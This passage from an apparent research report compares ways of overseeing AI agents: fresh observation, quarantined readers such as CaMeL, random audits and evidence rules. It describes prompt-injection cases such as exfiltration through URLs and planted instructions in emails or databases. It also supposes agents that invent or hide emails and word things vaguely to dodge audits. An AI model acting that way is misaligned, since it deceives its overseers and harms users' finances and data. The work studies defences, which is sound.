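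A critic that makes its own fresh observations can't check the agent's account reliably if the world has changed since the agent looked. Researchers can return a simulated app to an earlier state, and a company can keep snapshots of its own inbox, but nobody can restore a supplier's website or repeat a phone call. If the critic opens the live inbox and doesn't find a warning the agent reported, the agent may have invented it or a colleague may have deleted it. A hostile website can also show the agent and the critic different pages. Comparing the fresh observation with a log of what the agent saw would resolve many of these cases.

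Read-only tools can also leak data. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes an agent that looks up a private account number and then reads an email telling it to fetch a web address containing that number. Fetching the page changes nothing on the user's side, but the request sends the number to the attacker. Dongol proves that a monitor can prevent such leaks by permanently withdrawing every tool an injection could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. The proof covers agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, and injections that each trigger a single tool call. By the same reasoning, a critic should lose its web access before it opens the inbox.

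### Quarantined reading

Another model can read the email in the critic's place and return answers in a fixed format, so instructions planted in the email can't reach the critic directly.

The idea comes from defences for agents. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model can have the software display a summary of an email without seeing the summary.

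Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in this design when they introduced a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

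Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL deals with this:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any model reads the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs a value from the notes, it asks the quarantined model for one in a stated format, such as an email address.
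3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. If Bob's supposed address isn't on a trusted list, it can ask the user for approval.

As *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarises the design, an injection can therefore change the value of a variable but can't give the privileged model new instructions. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, though, and Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will start agreeing to everything.

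In the payment dispute, the critic would take the privileged role. It could ask the reading model whether the email reports a stolen account, a change of bank or neither, and whether it names the invoice. If the answer is "change of bank", the critic has caught the agent misreading the message. Ordinary software can report whether the message exists and when it arrived, so the critic doesn't have to trust a model for that. (Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic, according to Berschadski, but that critic has no quarantined reader to question.)

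Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, tried a strict version on agents that use websites. The reading model could answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, agents did as well as when they could see the full page, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the researchers' test injections succeeded. But on the software site GitLab, the agents couldn't answer questions such as what new feature someone was requesting, because the answer had to be free text. They could answer these questions when a user was able to approve the text first.

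An answer in the right format can still be false. A thief's email could contain an instruction to classify it as a genuine theft report, and if the reading model followed it, the critic would drop a sound objection. Nikolić and colleagues limit the damage by sending each piece of untrusted content to the reading model in a separate call. In the payment case, this would stop instructions in the thief's email from changing the answers about a later message from the real supplier. The critic should also keep secrets out of its questions, because in Dongol's model the attacker's false answer can depend on anything the question contains.

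Free text can undo the protection altogether. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never obeyed the instruction, but it included the summary in a request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the data out. A critic that quoted a reader's summary to an AI judge could cause the same problem.

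Summaries can mislead a critic even without an attack. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) borrowed CaMeL's division of roles for a monitor in which one model read the untrusted content and another decided whether the agent was doing harm. On tasks where users split harmful requests into innocent-looking parts, this monitor gave about a quarter of the harmless runs the highest possible suspicion score. A follow-up check attributed most of this to the reader's summary, which had primed the deciding model. Another two-model monitor, in which the reader supplied quotations, could keep false alarms within the researchers' 10% limit. A payment critic would work better if its reader supplied facts rather than an opinion on whether the email looks suspicious.

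Fixed questions also make it hard to follow one piece of evidence to the next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this kind of design can't handle tasks whose steps appear only in the untrusted data. If the warning email says that a letter sent in March explains everything, a critic that asked only about thefts and invoice numbers won't learn that the letter exists.

### Random full audits

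An operator can give the critic a narrow view of most runs and send the full record of a few, chosen at random, to an auditor. This is meant to make the agent behave honestly in every run, because it can't predict which ones will be audited.

Suppose the agent gains $g$ from an invented email that nobody catches and pays a penalty $L$ if an audit exposes it. If the chance of an audit is $p$ and audits always recognise inventions, then inventing an email is worth $(1-p)g-pL$ on average. The agent does better by not inventing one when

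$$pL>(1-p)g,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad L>\frac{1-p}{p}\,g.$$

At an audit rate of $p=0.05$, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain, and at $p=0.01$ it must exceed 99 times. If audits recognise only 90% of the inventions they check, a 5% audit rate catches 4.5% of all inventions, so the penalty must exceed about 21 times the gain.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes random checks for the informed oversight problem, with a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. The principle comes from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. In Saunders's example, an agent writes essays using a library too large for its overseer to read. The overseer checks each essay against a few random books and punishes any plagiarism it finds heavily enough that the agent never gains by copying. This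 assumes that at least one possible check would expose the offence and that the agent understands how the penalties work.

With a 5% audit rate, auditors would examine about 50 of the 1,000 held payments and find, on average, two or three of the 50 invented emails. They would miss most of the inventions, but the chance of missing all 50 is only about 8%, so they would probably discover that the agent invents emails. Reading a whole 200,000-token record cost $1.60 at the prices given earlier, so auditing one run in 20 would cost an average of eight cents per run and expose the confidential contents of only the audited runs. A credible penalty for hiding evidence also gives the agent a reason to disclose more, as it did in the model by Kartik and colleagues.

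Large penalties can make honest agents too cautious. In Saunders's example, an agent afraid of accidental plagiarism might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because fewer books could resemble the result. An accounts agent might release a payment despite a worrying email because it wasn't sure how an auditor would read the message. Saunders adds that an agent unsure whether an action is forbidden would prefer versions of it that are harder to detect. The accounts agent might therefore describe emails vaguely.

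A later audit can't recover money from a thief. A penalty also doesn't deter an agent that is indifferent to it, or one that expects a single success to be worth more than any later punishment. A low reward during training may change how a model behaves, but the threat of losing permissions next month matters only to an agent that cares what happens then. Some agents also invent emails by mistake, without considering the risk of an audit.

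### Objections that bind only with evidence

The operator can also limit the effect of a critic's objection, whatever the critic has seen. Under an evidence rule, an objection overturns the agent's decision only if it includes evidence that software or the judge can check.

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested such a rule with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In each task, a proposer chose one of seven policies. The policy had to stay close enough to what one party wanted and, within that limit, suit everyone else as well as possible. A reviewer saw the same information and the proposed choice, then recommended a policy.

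Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. With free authority, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal. Under the evidence rule, it did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and that the replacement didn't. Software checked the figures. Ali used the same two rules in a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects within a budget.

| Task | Reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled with free authority (of 96) | Correct proposals spoiled under the evidence rule (of 96) | Improvements the evidence rule blocked (of 96) |
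|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| Policies | Mistral | 85 | 0 | 6 |
| Public projects | Qwen | 57 | 0 | 49 |
| Public projects | Mistral | 39 | 0 | 84 |

The zeros follow from the rule, because nobody can prove that a correct proposal broke the limit. The experiment measured how much damage the rule prevented and how many useful changes it blocked. The last column counts cases where the proposal was within the limit but wasn't the best choice, and the reviewer found the best one. The rule blocked these improvements because there was no violation to prove. It let through nearly all the successful repairs of proposals that broke the limit.

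The better rule therefore depends on how often the proposer is already right. For public-project proposals that stayed within the limits, the evidence rule gave more correct results when more than 46% of the proposals were already correct with Qwen, or more than 68% with Mistral. The accounts agent, which is right about 95% of its holds, would be well above both thresholds, although stronger reviewers and real payments could change those thresholds.

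The reviewers had the same information as the proposer, so they spoiled correct proposals through poor judgement, not missing evidence. Letting them decline to intervene helped only one model. When Ali allowed the reviewers to keep the proposal, replace it or refer it to someone else, Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model referred any cases.

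Finance could require a critic that challenges a held payment to produce evidence, such as a log entry showing that the cited email doesn't exist or a later message in which the supplier withdrew the warning. A critic without access to the inbox or the log then couldn't persuade the manager to release the 950 sound holds, but it also couldn't get the 50 unsound ones released. An evidence rule therefore has to be combined with some way for the critic to obtain the evidence.

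It would also exclude reasonable suspicions that nobody can prove, such as a sense that the supplier's phrasing is wrong. Ali suggests sending disputes the rule doesn't cover to a person or a more expensive review, though the experiment didn't test this. The manager could treat an unproven objection as a reason to phone the supplier.

The table compares the five arrangements, each used alone, on the hazards in the payment case.

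| Arrangement | Invented email | Second email the agent left out | Instructions planted in an email | Exposure of private data | Unfounded objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure on request | Exposes it if the log is complete | Finds it only if the agent opened it and the critic knows to ask | Can reach the critic | Requested items only | The log can rebut many |
| Fresh observation | Exposes it if the inbox hasn't changed | Can find it | Can reach the critic | Everything the critic can open | Can arise if a real email has gone |
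| Quarantined reading | Exposes it if software can check that the message exists | Finds it if the critic asks about every message | Can falsify answers but not give the critic orders | The reader sees the text and the critic sees the answers | Can arise from false answers |
| Random full audits | May deter it, but most cases escape inspection | May deter the omission | Can reach the auditor | Audited runs only | No protection |
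| Evidence rule | No help finding it | No help finding it | Can silence the critic but not make a baseless objection bind | Only what the critic submits as proof | Have no binding effect |
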